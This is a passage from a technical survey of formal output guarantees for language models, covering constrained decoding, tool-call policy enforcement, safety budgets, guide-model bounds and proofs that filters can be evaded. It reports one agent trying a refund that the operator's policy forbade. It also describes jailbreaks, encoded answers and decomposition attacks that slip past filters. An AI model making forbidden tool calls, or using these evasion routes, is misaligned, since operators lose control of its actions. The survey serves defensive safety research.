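Nagy and colleagues define two properties that a constrained decoder should have. It is sound if every text it returns is permitted, and complete if it returns every permitted text with a probability above zero. A parcel chatbot that always answered "no" would be sound but incomplete. Ordinary softmax sampling is complete, up to the length limit, but not sound.

The monitor can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a partial text that can't be completed, the program wastes time on it, but won't return forbidden text as long as it checks the finished text first. If the monitor rejects a partial text that could have been completed, some permitted answers become unreachable. A monitor can avoid both mistakes for context-free grammars, but for some richer constraints this is impossible and the designer has to choose which mistake to allow.

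A decoder that uses top-k or top-p sampling can't be complete in the full sense, but Nagy and colleagues prove a weaker property for it. If the monitor never rejects a completable text, every permitted text that the model could produce without the constraint remains possible and is at least as likely as before.

### Why the prompt and the vocabulary don't matter

Alpay and Senturk give a short proof of soundness for grammars. At the beginning, the text can be completed into a permitted text, provided that at least one exists. The mask allows only tokens that keep the text completable, and it allows the end marker only when the text is already permitted. Any text that the program finishes is therefore permitted.

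As with a token ban, the guarantee doesn't depend on the prompt, the training or the size of the vocabulary. A jailbreak could make the parcel chatbot answer "yes" instead of "no", or "in 900 days", but it couldn't produce anything outside the three forms. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the mask blocks 199,997 of them at the first step.

A grammar constraint depends on the software that enforces it. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on grammar fragments, assume that the masking program implements the grammar exactly. They tested this assumption but did not prove it.

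The four steps also assume that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several blanks at once, so a separate mask for each blank is not enough. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is legal in either position, but a model that fills both positions independently can write "..".

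Their solution treats each permitted text as a path through an automaton. At every step, the program samples a complete path, weighted by the model's probabilities for the tokens along it. It picks the middle state first and then works on both halves in parallel, so doubling the text's length adds about one more round. On a test of calls to outside software, the method raised the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model took its most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random. It added less than 5% to the running time. Every constrained answer had the required format, so the remaining errors were well-formed calls that did the wrong thing.

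### Dead ends

The guarantee covers only finished texts. The parcel automaton lets the model write "in 3333…" indefinitely, since "days" could always come next. If the answer reaches its length limit before the sentence is complete, the customer gets a fragment.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Llama 3.1 8B had to write calls to outside software in JSON, with at most 128 tokens. Under ordinary constrained decoding, only 95.3% of the results satisfied the constraint, even with four candidate answers in progress at once.

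Their remedy takes the length limit into account. Working backwards from the accepting states, the program records which states can still reach one within the remaining tokens. If the parcel chatbot has a limit of four tokens, including the end marker, two are left after "in 3". These must be "days" and the end marker, so the mask blocks a second digit. The remedy raised the share of valid results to 100%. Generation took 1.10 times as long as without any constraint, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary constrained decoding. The method requires a finite automaton, which can be large. The one for database queries had about 32,000 states.

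The backtracking method of Iturbide and colleagues can record which choices led to the dead ends that top-k sampling causes, so failures become rarer each time the program runs.

A third kind is harder to fix, because a legal continuation exists but doesn't fit the code the model has been writing. In one of Nagy and colleagues' examples, CodeLlama 7B declared a quantity as constant and tried to change it a few lines later. A mask can block the change, but the declaration is already part of the program. Models then tend to generate blank lines or comments, and sometimes arithmetic nested so deeply that the monitor times out.

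### Distorted probabilities

Masking one step at a time also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. Alpay and Senturk show this with a language of two texts, "a" and "ba". Their model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then stops 10% of the time, so it writes "a" with a probability of 0.06. It starts with "b" 40% of the time, then continues with "a" 1% of the time and always stops there, so it writes "ba" with a probability of 0.004. Otherwise, it writes a forbidden text.

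Both first tokens are completable, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%. After that, it forces the rest.

| Text | Original model | With masking | Original model, permitted texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6% | 60% | 94% |
| ba | 0.4% | 40% | 6% |

The last column shows what someone would get by running the original model many times and throwing away every forbidden text. To match it, the program would have to choose token t after text u with probability

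$$P(t \mid u, \mathcal{L}) = \frac{P(t \mid u)\, c(ut)}{\sum_{t'} P(t' \mid u)\, c(ut')}$$

where c(ut) is the probability that the original model, continuing from there, would end with a permitted text. A mask in effect replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero, so a one-in-a-million chance of success counts as much as a certainty.

The distortion can undo some of the effect of safety training, although it doesn't weaken the guarantee. If "ba" in the example were a harmful text that training had made rare but the language still permitted, masking would make it a hundred times more likely than it was in the original model. Discarding the forbidden texts instead would still raise its probability to 6%.

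Discarding is also slow. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 answers fitted the required grammar. They therefore start with a masked text and revise it. In each round, the program cuts the current text w at some point, writes a new ending under the mask, and replaces w with the new text w′ with probability

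$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(w')\, q(w \mid w')}{P(w)\, q(w' \mid w)}\right\}$$

Here P is the original model's probability for a text, and q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current text is w. Every draft is permitted, so the program can stop after any round.

In the two-text example, suppose the program always starts again from scratch, so it proposes "a" 60% of the time and "ba" 40%. It always accepts a change from "ba" to "a". It accepts a change from "a" to "ba" with probability (0.004 × 0.6)/(0.06 × 0.4), or 10%. The share of "ba" falls from 40% to 18% after one round and to 8% after three, close to the correct 6%.

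In tests with real grammars, ten rounds reduced a standard measure of the distortion by a factor of 2 to 5 on average, depending on how the program chose where to cut. Each text requires up to ten extra drafts. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested only one language model.

Dang and colleagues instead estimate c directly. They train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, and use it to predict which partial texts are likely to end well. Their program develops several partial texts at once, copying the promising ones and dropping others. With 16 at a time, this raised the share of correct JSON calls from 69.7% to 71.6%, but each token took 10.2 times as long as without constraints. With a smaller imitation model, the share reached 71.5% and each token took 3.1 times as long. Most developers would probably not accept this slowdown for a gain of about two percentage points,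 so they are likely to leave the distortion uncorrected.

### Names, types and program behaviour

A grammar can require a variable name in a certain place, but it can't require that the variable has been declared. Zhang and colleagues build that part of the mask while the model writes. Whenever the model declares a name, the program adds it to a list, and later masks permit only names on the list. They prove that any finite set of grammars prepared in advance must either allow some undeclared names or block some declared ones.

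They compared this with cheaper methods on 60 database queries, using a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct result | Nonexistent columns | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 70.0% | 11 | 22.9 |
| Legal columns listed in the prompt | 93.3% | 4 | 17.2 |
| Up to four retries | 90.0% | 5 | 40.0 |
| Mask that permits only legal columns | 100% | 0 | 6.6 |

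Instructions and retries helped a lot, but only the mask ruled the error out. The perfect score for correct results is less impressive because the masked model had far fewer choices to make. The mask guarantees only that the columns exist. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to a command that switches between versions of a project, every version the model named existed, but the method did not ensure that it was the one the user wanted. Across the models and tasks they timed, the system produced 17.3% fewer tokens per second on average than unconstrained generation.

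ChopChop, a system by Nagy and colleagues, also constrains what a program means. The user supplies a grammar and functions that remove unsuitable programs from the set of possible completions. For example, if the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total and the model has written "1+2", it can add another digit, since "1+221" would qualify, but it can't add a plus sign, because the sum would then include 2, which is even.

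Nagy and colleagues used the system to enforce type safety, which prevents mistakes such as using text where the program needs a number. Three models each attempted 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures. Without constraints, 72% of the programs compiled, compared with 86% with the type constraint. A grammar alone lowered the share to 60%, mainly because it covered only part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have worked. Constrained runs could still fail by exceeding a 150-second limit. For CodeLlama 13B, which needs about 81 milliseconds per token, the type checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds.

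ChopChop can also require a rewritten program to be equivalent to the original. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so ChopChop accepts only programs that a fixed list of algebraic rules can produce from the original, such as swapping the two sides of an addition. It rejects equivalent programs that these rules can't produce. With the constraint, the models succeeded in 124 of 150 attempts, compared with 26 without it.

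*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically translates the published specification of an online service, such as Slack or Google Calendar, into a pattern that every request must match. This eliminated illegal addresses and arguments. The number of correct requests roughly tripled when the models had to write the whole request. The models still made errors, since a legal request can still be the wrong one.

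### Rules for what an agent may do

The most useful constraints for safety apply to actions. An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Each tool call has a fixed form, and many company policies about tool calls are precise enough to write as formulas.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such policies. One rule requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C records every call and its result. When the model proposes another call, the system translates the rules and the record into logic, and a solver checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to propose something else.

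When a model runs on the user's own computers, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing a call. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so for their models Agent-C checks each complete call before carrying it out. Both methods guarantee that no forbidden call takes effect.

In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4% of the time without Agent-C and 100% with it. GPT-5 rose from 83.7% to 100%. The share of tasks completed within the policies also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. In one case, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account, although the policy in Claude's instructions allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude tried to make the refund, and Agent-C blocked it.

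This is a clear case of a formal rule being enough where training and instructions were not. However, the 100% figure measures agreement with the rules as written. The published refund rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", while the policy requires an existing card. Unless another check confirms that the card exists, the rule allows refunds that the policy forbids.

### Why "harmful" has no such grammar

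Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a letter to a grandmother asking to borrow £2,000. A grammar can require a greeting and a signature and limit the length. But the same text is harmless if it comes from a grandson whose car has broken down and fraudulent if it comes from a stranger pretending to be him. A formal language either contains a text or doesn't, so no grammar can allow the letter for the grandson and block it for the stranger.

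The company could forbid all letters that ask for money, but this would block honest requests and miss frauds that begin with a letter that never mentions money. It could instead permit only letters that its staff have approved. This would guarantee that the chatbot never produces unapproved text, but the chatbot could then only choose from a list of existing letters. Even where someone can define a kind of harm exactly, there may be no algorithm that detects every case.

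Any grammar loose enough for conversation must allow free text. A JSON answer, for example, often has a message field that accepts almost any sentence. Free text can also appear where nobody intended it. In one of Nagy and colleagues' tests, a grammar for a small programming language was meant to limit CodeLlama 7B to code, but the model wrote an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program". The grammar permitted it because each word could be the name of a function or a variable. The stricter equivalence constraint would have blocked the sentence because those names were undefined, but that constraint needs an original program to compare with, and ordinary conversation has none.

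Output that follows a strict format can still be harmful. A hospital system might accept only the name of an approved drug and a dose between 1 and 500 milligrams. A dose of 400 milligrams fits that format but may be dangerous for a small child. Further rules could account for the patient's weight and check for allergies, but each rule covers only a danger that someone has foreseen and described, and it works only if the system has the correct data.

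Constraints are also not safeguards in themselves, since whoever sets them can use them against a model's refusals.

Formal rules therefore fit best where a system acts or fills in a form, because people can often specify the permitted actions even when they can't specify the permitted sentences. Agent-C's rules, for example, apply to tool calls but not to the agent's messages, so an agent could handle a refund correctly and still give the customer false information about it.

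## Decoding rules that bound the probability of unsafe text

An agent's messages to customers are free text, and no grammar can separate the harmful ones from the rest. Some researchers therefore try to make harmful text provably unlikely instead of impossible. Their programs still intervene while the model writes, but instead of a list of permitted texts, they use either a harm score from a trained model or the probability that a second, more limited language model would have written the same text.

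### A budget for harm

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which gives every answer a safety budget, set to 10 in the experiments. A separate cost model scores the harm in the text as it grows, and the program subtracts each score from the budget. If successive pieces of an answer score 2, 3 and 6, the budget falls from 10 to 8, 5 and then −1, and the answer counts as unsafe.

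If $c_t$ is the cost at token t and $z_t$ the budget left before it, the update is

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = 10$$

The number γ, here 0.999, makes later costs count slightly less than earlier ones. The program includes the remaining budget in the state of the conversation, along with the prompt and the text so far.

Older methods multiply a harm score by a fixed weight and subtract the result from a helpfulness score, so a harmful answer can still score well if it is helpful enough. In InferenceGuard's theory, any text that has used up its harm budget instead receives an infinite penalty, which no amount of helpfulness can offset.

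Ji and colleagues prove that the best possible way of choosing tokens under this penalty is safe "almost surely", which means with probability 1. If the best method produced an over-budget text with probability above zero, its average penalty would be infinite. But the theorem assumes that this average is finite, so the probability must be zero.

The actual program can only search for good answers. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter, and extends those. A critic network with about 0.7 billion parameters uses the model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. If no continuation looks safe, the program tries once more, avoiding the tokens used in the failed attempts.

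Ji and colleagues tested the program on Alpaca 7B, which has no safety training, and on the safety-trained Beaver 7B, using prompts from a standard safety dataset.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: time per answer | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.47% | 1.1 s | 75.89% | 1.2 s |
| Best of 200 answers, with the budget | 60.07% | 58 s | 97.76% | 58 s |
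| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 65 s | 99.7% | 39 s |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 71 s | 100% | 39 s |

### Why "almost surely" became 91%

The program differs in several ways from the ideal method that the theorem describes. Most importantly, the program can choose only among continuations that the model proposes. If all of them exceed the budget, it returns the best one anyway. This is presumably why 9% of Alpaca's answers failed.

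The program also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. A finite penalty of P on a text with probability p adds only pP to the average, so even an ideal method might accept a small risk in return for more helpful answers. The critic can also make mistakes. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, so that a spent budget can't recover. But the average costs that Ji and colleagues report for InferenceGuard are below zero on both models, so the raw scores don't meet this assumption.

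Beaver's perfect result is due in good part to its safety training. The model alone stayed within budget three quarters of the time, and picking the best of 200 answers raised this to almost 98%. A search works much better when the model already generates plenty of safe text. If the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the dataset's test set, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

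A simple way to remove the gap for both models would be to return a fixed refusal whenever every candidate exceeds the budget, much as commercial systems block an answer that a classifier flags. The answer to every prompt would then be within budget, however poor the search, as long as the refusal itself is within budget. Alpaca would refuse about one prompt in eleven.

That would be a hard guarantee about the cost model's scores, not about harm. The same cost model guided the search and graded the answers, so a harmful answer that it wrongly scored as safe would count as a success. Searching over many continuations also makes such errors more likely to affect the output. Suppose that all 128 continuations are harmful and that the cost model wrongly passes 1% of harmful texts. If its errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that it passes at least one, which the program would then select.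 Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

A high safety score can also come from useless text. One rival method used the cost model to guide the choice of each token and kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within budget. But the average helpfulness score fell to 0.01, from 5.83 for Beaver alone, and many of the answers were barely coherent.

### Barriers

Engineers have a related tool for keeping robots and other machines within safe limits, the control barrier function. It is a function h that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The controller permits a step from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ only if

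$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\, h(s_t)$$

where η is a number above 0 and at most 1. With η = 0.25 and a starting value of 0.8, h may fall to 0.6 after one step, 0.45 after two and about 0.34 after three, but it can never become negative. With η = 1 the rule is an ordinary threshold, which lets h fall to zero in a single step. A smaller η slows the approach to the boundary, so the controller has more time to turn back.

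For a language model, the state can be the text so far or the model's internal activations, and h is a learned safety score. The program blocks tokens that would break the rule or adjusts the activations until they satisfy it. BarrierSteer, the steering method mentioned at the start, adjusts the activations.

The proof that h stays positive assumes that the process starts in a safe state and that at least one permitted move exists at every step. An engineer can often derive h for a robot from the laws of motion, but harmful text has no such laws, so h is a learned score instead. If that score is positive for a harmful answer, the rule permits the answer.

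### Checking one claim at a time

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. The language model writes one claim at a time, usually about one sentence long, and the guardrail model checks the text so far. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the latest claim and has the language model write it again. If the language model gets stuck, the program slightly alters the model's stored internal state to make the next attempt more varied.

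To bound the remaining risk, Kang and colleagues run the whole system on N sample prompts and average the guardrail model's risk scores. Call this average R. The true average risk then lies below b with confidence 1 − δ, where b is the number above R that satisfies

$$N\left[R \ln\frac{R}{b} + (1-R)\ln\frac{1-R}{1-b}\right] = \ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

They also calculate a second limit from the binomial distribution and use whichever is lower. With 1,000 prompts, an average score of 5% and 95% confidence, the limit is about 7%. If the average score is zero, the formula gives about 3/N, the same as the rule for counting failures.

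Kang and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.1 models, using harmful requests with added text optimised to defeat the language model. In every configuration they certified for a risk of 10%, the measured risk stayed below that level. An answer took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 if the guardrail model reused its earlier computations. Picking the safest of ten complete answers took more than 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

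This statistical bound covers the average over prompts, so it is closer to an ordinary safety test than to a bound for every prompt. It holds only if future prompts come from the same source as the sample. The experiment's attacks targeted only the language model, so an attacker who also adapted to the guardrail model might do better. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack could break the bound and that it depends heavily on the classifier's quality. A 10% limit is also far above the 10^−9 that a busy service might need.

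In another theorem, they claim that the program produces approved texts in the same proportions as the original model does, provided that once the guardrail model has rejected the beginning of an answer, it rejects every continuation. The theorem is false in general. Real classifiers also may not satisfy its assumption, since an answer can begin with a dangerous myth and then correct it.

A small example contradicts this. Suppose a model opens with claim A half the time and claim B the other half, and the guardrail model approves both. The second claim passes 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Among the original model's approved answers, 10% open with A. But the program rewrites only the second claim, so half of its answers open with A. Masks distort probabilities in the same way. The mistake doesn't affect the risk bound, because the bound comes from measuring the program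 as it runs.

### A guide that never sees the prompt

If a harm score is computed from the prompt, or from text that the prompt has shaped, an attacker can try to manipulate the score by changing the prompt. Emde and colleagues, whose definition of a bound for every prompt appeared at the start, built a system called VALID that avoids this with a second language model, the guide. The guide is small and trained only on text about the chatbot's intended subject. It never receives the user's prompt and only computes how probable a finished answer would be as text on that subject.

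Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model answers prompt x with text y, and let G(y) be the guide's probability for y. The operator chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of attempts T. For each prompt, the program then does the following:

1. The main model writes a complete answer y, with N tokens.
2. The program computes the base-2 logarithm of L(y | x)/G(y).
3. If the result is at most kN, the user gets the answer.
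4. Otherwise, the program discards the answer and returns to the first step. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

The threshold grows with N because the ratio also grows with N. If the main model assigns each token twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio is 2 for one token and about a million for 20 tokens.

For example, a health chatbot with k = 3 and T = 1 might have two possible answers of 20 tokens each. The main model gives each token of either answer a probability of 0.5.

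| | Health advice | Instructions for tax fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Guide's probability per token | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Ratio per token | 2.5 | 50 |
| Base-2 logarithm per token | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Result with k = 3 | Accepted | Rejected |

### The proof

Write M(y | x) for the probability that the whole system answers prompt x with text y. Emde and colleagues prove that

$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

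Choose any prompt x and any text y. If y fails the check after this prompt, the system never returns it, so M(y | x) is zero and the bound holds. If y passes, then by the rule in step 3

$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot G(y)$$

The main model writes y with probability L(y | x) on each attempt, so the probability that the system returns y within T attempts is at most T · L(y | x). The bound follows from this. Its right-hand side doesn't include the prompt, because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input.

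For the instructions for tax fraud, the guide's probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, so the bound is

$$2^{60} \times 1 \times 10^{-40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-22}$$

No jailbreak can raise the probability of this exact text above that number. Wolf and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, a long enough prompt can make bad behaviour almost certain. Such a prompt might raise L(y | x) to nearly 1, but VALID would then reject the text. To get this text past the check, an attacker has to find a prompt after which the model is very unlikely to write it.

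With k = 3, the bound multiplies each token's guide probability by 8. For the health advice, this gives 1.6 per token and about 12,000 for the whole text. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound doesn't restrict that answer. In general, the bound shrinks as the text gets longer if the guide's typical probability per token is below 1/8, and is useless if that probability is above 1/8.

The proof requires L(y | x) to be the probability with which the program actually samples the text. If the program used top-p sampling or a low temperature but computed L from the ordinary softmax, the model could write y with a higher probability than the L used in the check. The proof holds regardless of the quality of the main model and the guide, although a poor guide makes the bound less useful.

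### From one text to a whole set

To bound the probability of producing any text that explains tax fraud, an operator has to add up the bounds for the individual texts. With 10^22 forbidden texts like the one in the example, the sum is about 1.2. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound rules nothing out.

With only 13 suitable tokens to choose from at each of 20 positions, a writer can produce more than 10^22 versions of a passage. The bound also applies to a single token sequence, so different tokenisations of the same sentence count separately, although the guide would usually give the odd tokenisations very low probabilities.

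The number of texts is not the quantity that matters in the end. If F is the set of forbidden texts with N tokens, adding up the bounds gives

$$P(\text{forbidden answer of } N \text{ tokens} \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(F)$$

where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing any of them. A huge set of gibberish could have a tiny total. But the total has to be extraordinarily small for the bound to be useful. In the example, a bound of 10^−9 for the whole set requires G(F) to be below about 9 × 10^−28. By the 3/n rule, someone who wanted to confirm this by sampling from the guide would need over 10^27 samples without a forbidden text. At 100 tokens the factor 2^(kN) alone is about 2 × 10^90.

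A prompt could exploit this gap only by making the model spread its probability over so many forbidden answers that each is unlikely enough to pass the check, even though together they are very likely. Yang and colleagues found that alignment training makes models concentrate their probability on few continuations, so a typical forbidden answer would be far too probable to pass. This is a reason to expect VALID to work better than its whole-set bound suggests, but the finding concerns ordinary prompts and doesn't prove anything about the worst-case prompt.

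### What the bound costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. They chose k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of texts on the right subject. With that k, 95% of the texts on other subjects had a bound below 10^−10 in all three cases.

The medical system used Llama 3 8B as its main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The guide trained first on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, then on answers the main model had written. Its training took about two hours on eight high-end chips.

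Emde and colleagues then required the bound to stay below a fixed limit for every text in a test set of non-medical answers. With the limit at 10^−5, the system wrongly rejected 15% of the medical answers. They also measured the effect on scores in PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the check accepted the test's own written answer.

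| Limit for any one non-medical test answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 10^−5 | 66.7% |
| 10^−10 | 47.7% |

The service in their example needs a limit of about 10^−9, close to the last row. At 10^−5, the certificate would allow a single forbidden text to appear about 3,000 times a year.

Setting k involves the same trade-off. VALID best separated medical answers from others at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of the non-medical answers and 1% of the medical ones. In the tax-fraud example, however, raising k from 3 to 5.35 would weaken the bound from about 10^−22 to about 10^−8.

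Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved wrongful rejections at many settings, and it makes the bound on the probability of unsafe text only five times higher. But each extra attempt takes time, and the user can't see any of the answer until the check is complete.

### Why it suits narrow subjects

VALID needs a guide model that assigns much higher probability to permitted texts than to forbidden ones. This is feasible for a health chatbot that mustn't discuss tax fraud, because a model trained only on medical text is very unlikely to generate a coherent plan for evading tax. A general-purpose assistant has to discuss chemistry, law, computer security and almost everything else. Its guide would have to be trained on all those subjects, and would then assign fairly high probability to much harmful text about them too.

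Emde and colleagues also expect that the guide often can't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. Advice to take two tablets and advice to take twenty may look almost equally medical. They describe the method as suited to "shushing" a model, not aligning it.

Because the guide ignores the prompt, it can also approve an answer that is on the right subject only by accident. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot is asked how often to shower and answers "Once a year". The guide could approve this bad advice because the same words are a sensible reply to a question about how often a tax report is due. Training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers would help. Short answers are also harder to screen because even a limited guide may give them a high probability. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues focused on answers of at least ten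 tokens.

Using the guide alone would avoid the need for a check, but the guide would be a much worse chatbot. In a small experiment on sorting numbers, a model with the guide's design and training produced valid results 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the larger general model.

### The same idea for copyrighted text

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply a similar comparison to copying. They pair a "risky" model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. VALID checks complete answers, whereas Anchored Decoding changes the probabilities of each token. If $p_r$ and $p_s$ are the probabilities from the risky and the safe model, the program samples from

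$$p^* \propto p_s^{\,w} \, p_r^{\,1-w}$$

At every step, the method chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that keeps p* as close as possible to the risky model without letting it differ from the safe one by more than an allowed amount. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to limit drift in safety training.

The operator sets a budget of k per token, so the budget for a whole answer is K = k times the maximum length. The program saves whatever it doesn't use on easy tokens for later ones. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text the risky model has memorised, because copying tends to begin early in an answer. The two models normally need the same vocabulary, but He and colleagues also built a version that compares them byte by byte, so it works with different tokenizers.

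They tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and measured how far each method reduced copying toward the safe model's level. For the pair of Llama 3.1 70B and a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters, they compared the most useful settings that closed at least 75% of the gap.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
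| Blocking copied sequences | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| Best rival method with two models | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the risky model alone. Blocking copied sequences, the approach Ippolito and colleagues tested, reached the 75% level for only one of the six pairs.

The formal guarantee is weaker than VALID's in two respects. The safe model sees the prompt, so a prompt that makes it more likely to write a passage also loosens the limit on the combined system. The main version also limits the average divergence, which permits large deviations on a few texts. If the safe model gives a passage probability q, a budget of K implies only that

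$$P(\text{passage}) \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

If the safe model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 1%, q is 10^−100. He et al. tried values of k from 0.1 to 20 for answers of up to 200 tokens, which gives budgets from 20 to 4,000. The smallest budget limits the probability of the passage to about 9%. A budget of 200 limits it to 87%, and at 230 the limit disappears. The large reduction in copying is therefore mainly an experimental result.

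He and colleagues also describe a worst-case version, in which no text can be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. With a budget of 20, the probability of the same passage would be below 10^−91. In their tests, this version offered a better balance between copying and fluency than the main version, but a worse balance between copying and factual accuracy.

They caution that neither version certifies that a text is legally free of infringement, and that the guarantee means little unless the safe model had no access to copyrighted work. Developers can build such a model for copyright by choosing its training data, but this approach doesn't work for harm in general, because a model trained only on harmless text may still combine what it has learned into something dangerous.

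## What no filter on text can catch, and what else can be done

To offer the guarantee that safety training lacks, a filter would have to stop every harmful answer to every prompt. It would also have to let harmless answers through, since a filter that blocks everything is useless. Several papers offer proofs that filters can't meet this standard, but the proofs rely on very different assumptions, and some establish much less than they appear to.

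In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) distinguish syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern what the text means or does. A ban on a certain word is syntactic, while a ban on instructions for tax fraud is semantic.

### Predicting what a program will do

Models often write computer programs, so a filter may have to work out what a program would do if someone ran it. No filter can always tell, for example, whether a program would ever delete the user's files. To see why, suppose a filter could, and suppose we add a line that deletes the files to the end of a program Q that doesn't touch them. The new program deletes the files if Q finishes, and not otherwise, so the filter could tell whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result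 to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. The theorem also rules out only filters that judge every program correctly. A filter can still block whatever it can't prove harmless, much as ChopChop accepts only those rewritten programs that a fixed list of rules can produce. This stops every harmful program but also blocks some useful ones. Safety training has no advantage here, because a model deciding whether to write a program has the same problem of determining whether it is harmful.

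### The same meaning in another form

A harmful text is still harmful when translated or encoded if the reader can recover the original. Glukhov and colleagues use this as the basis for a second proof, which also covers texts of limited length. Let g be a reversible rule that turns every text into another. They argue that a filter that forbids a text y must also forbid g(y) if the reader knows how to reverse g.

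Suppose a filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text x and forbidden text y, there is a reversible rule that swaps the two and leaves all other texts unchanged. A reader who knows this rule can recover y from x, so the filter should have forbidden x. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text. A filter without access to the reader's rule must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

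The proof assumes that the filter checks only the answer and that the model will apply any rule the user gives it, but neither has to be true. Anthropic's exchange classifier also checks the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover such filters. A safety-trained model may also refuse to disguise a harmful answer, in which case training prevents an output that the filter couldn't detect.

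The swap in the proof is also impractical, because a user who could describe it would already know y. Real attackers need a rule they can use without knowing the answer. The simplest such rules produce text that looks odd, and a filter can block text it can't parse, although this also blocks some harmless text in unusual formats.

### Permitted answers that add up

A filter that judges one answer at a time can miss harm that comes from combining several. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

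$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the way to put the pieces together. A malicious program, for example, may consist of functions that ordinary software also needs. If the user asks for each function in a separate conversation, the filter never sees S.

Even a filter that permits only "yes" and "no" can let forbidden text through, because each answer can carry one bit of information. About 1,760 answers could convey any 100-token text from a vocabulary of 200,000. The parcel chatbot's grammar permits both words, and its guarantee covers the form of each answer but not what a long series of answers might reveal. However, the model would have to be able to produce the forbidden text and give answers that encode it.

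The user also needs some knowledge to combine the answers. If a model supplies only single letters, the user must already know the text to put them in order, so the model gives no help. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think the practical risk needs assessing case by case.

A service can try to detect such attacks by looking for patterns across requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines how well this works when the attacker uses accounts the service can't link. The attacks in the study needed 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, or about 31 for each. Blocking a piece because an attacker might want it would therefore also affect many honest users.

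The defence can still work if honest users return in recognisable groups, because an attacker's new accounts then stand out. But that result assumes the attacker makes a single attempt. The advantage disappears if they can try again and learn from what the service blocks.

### What cryptography can hide from a filter

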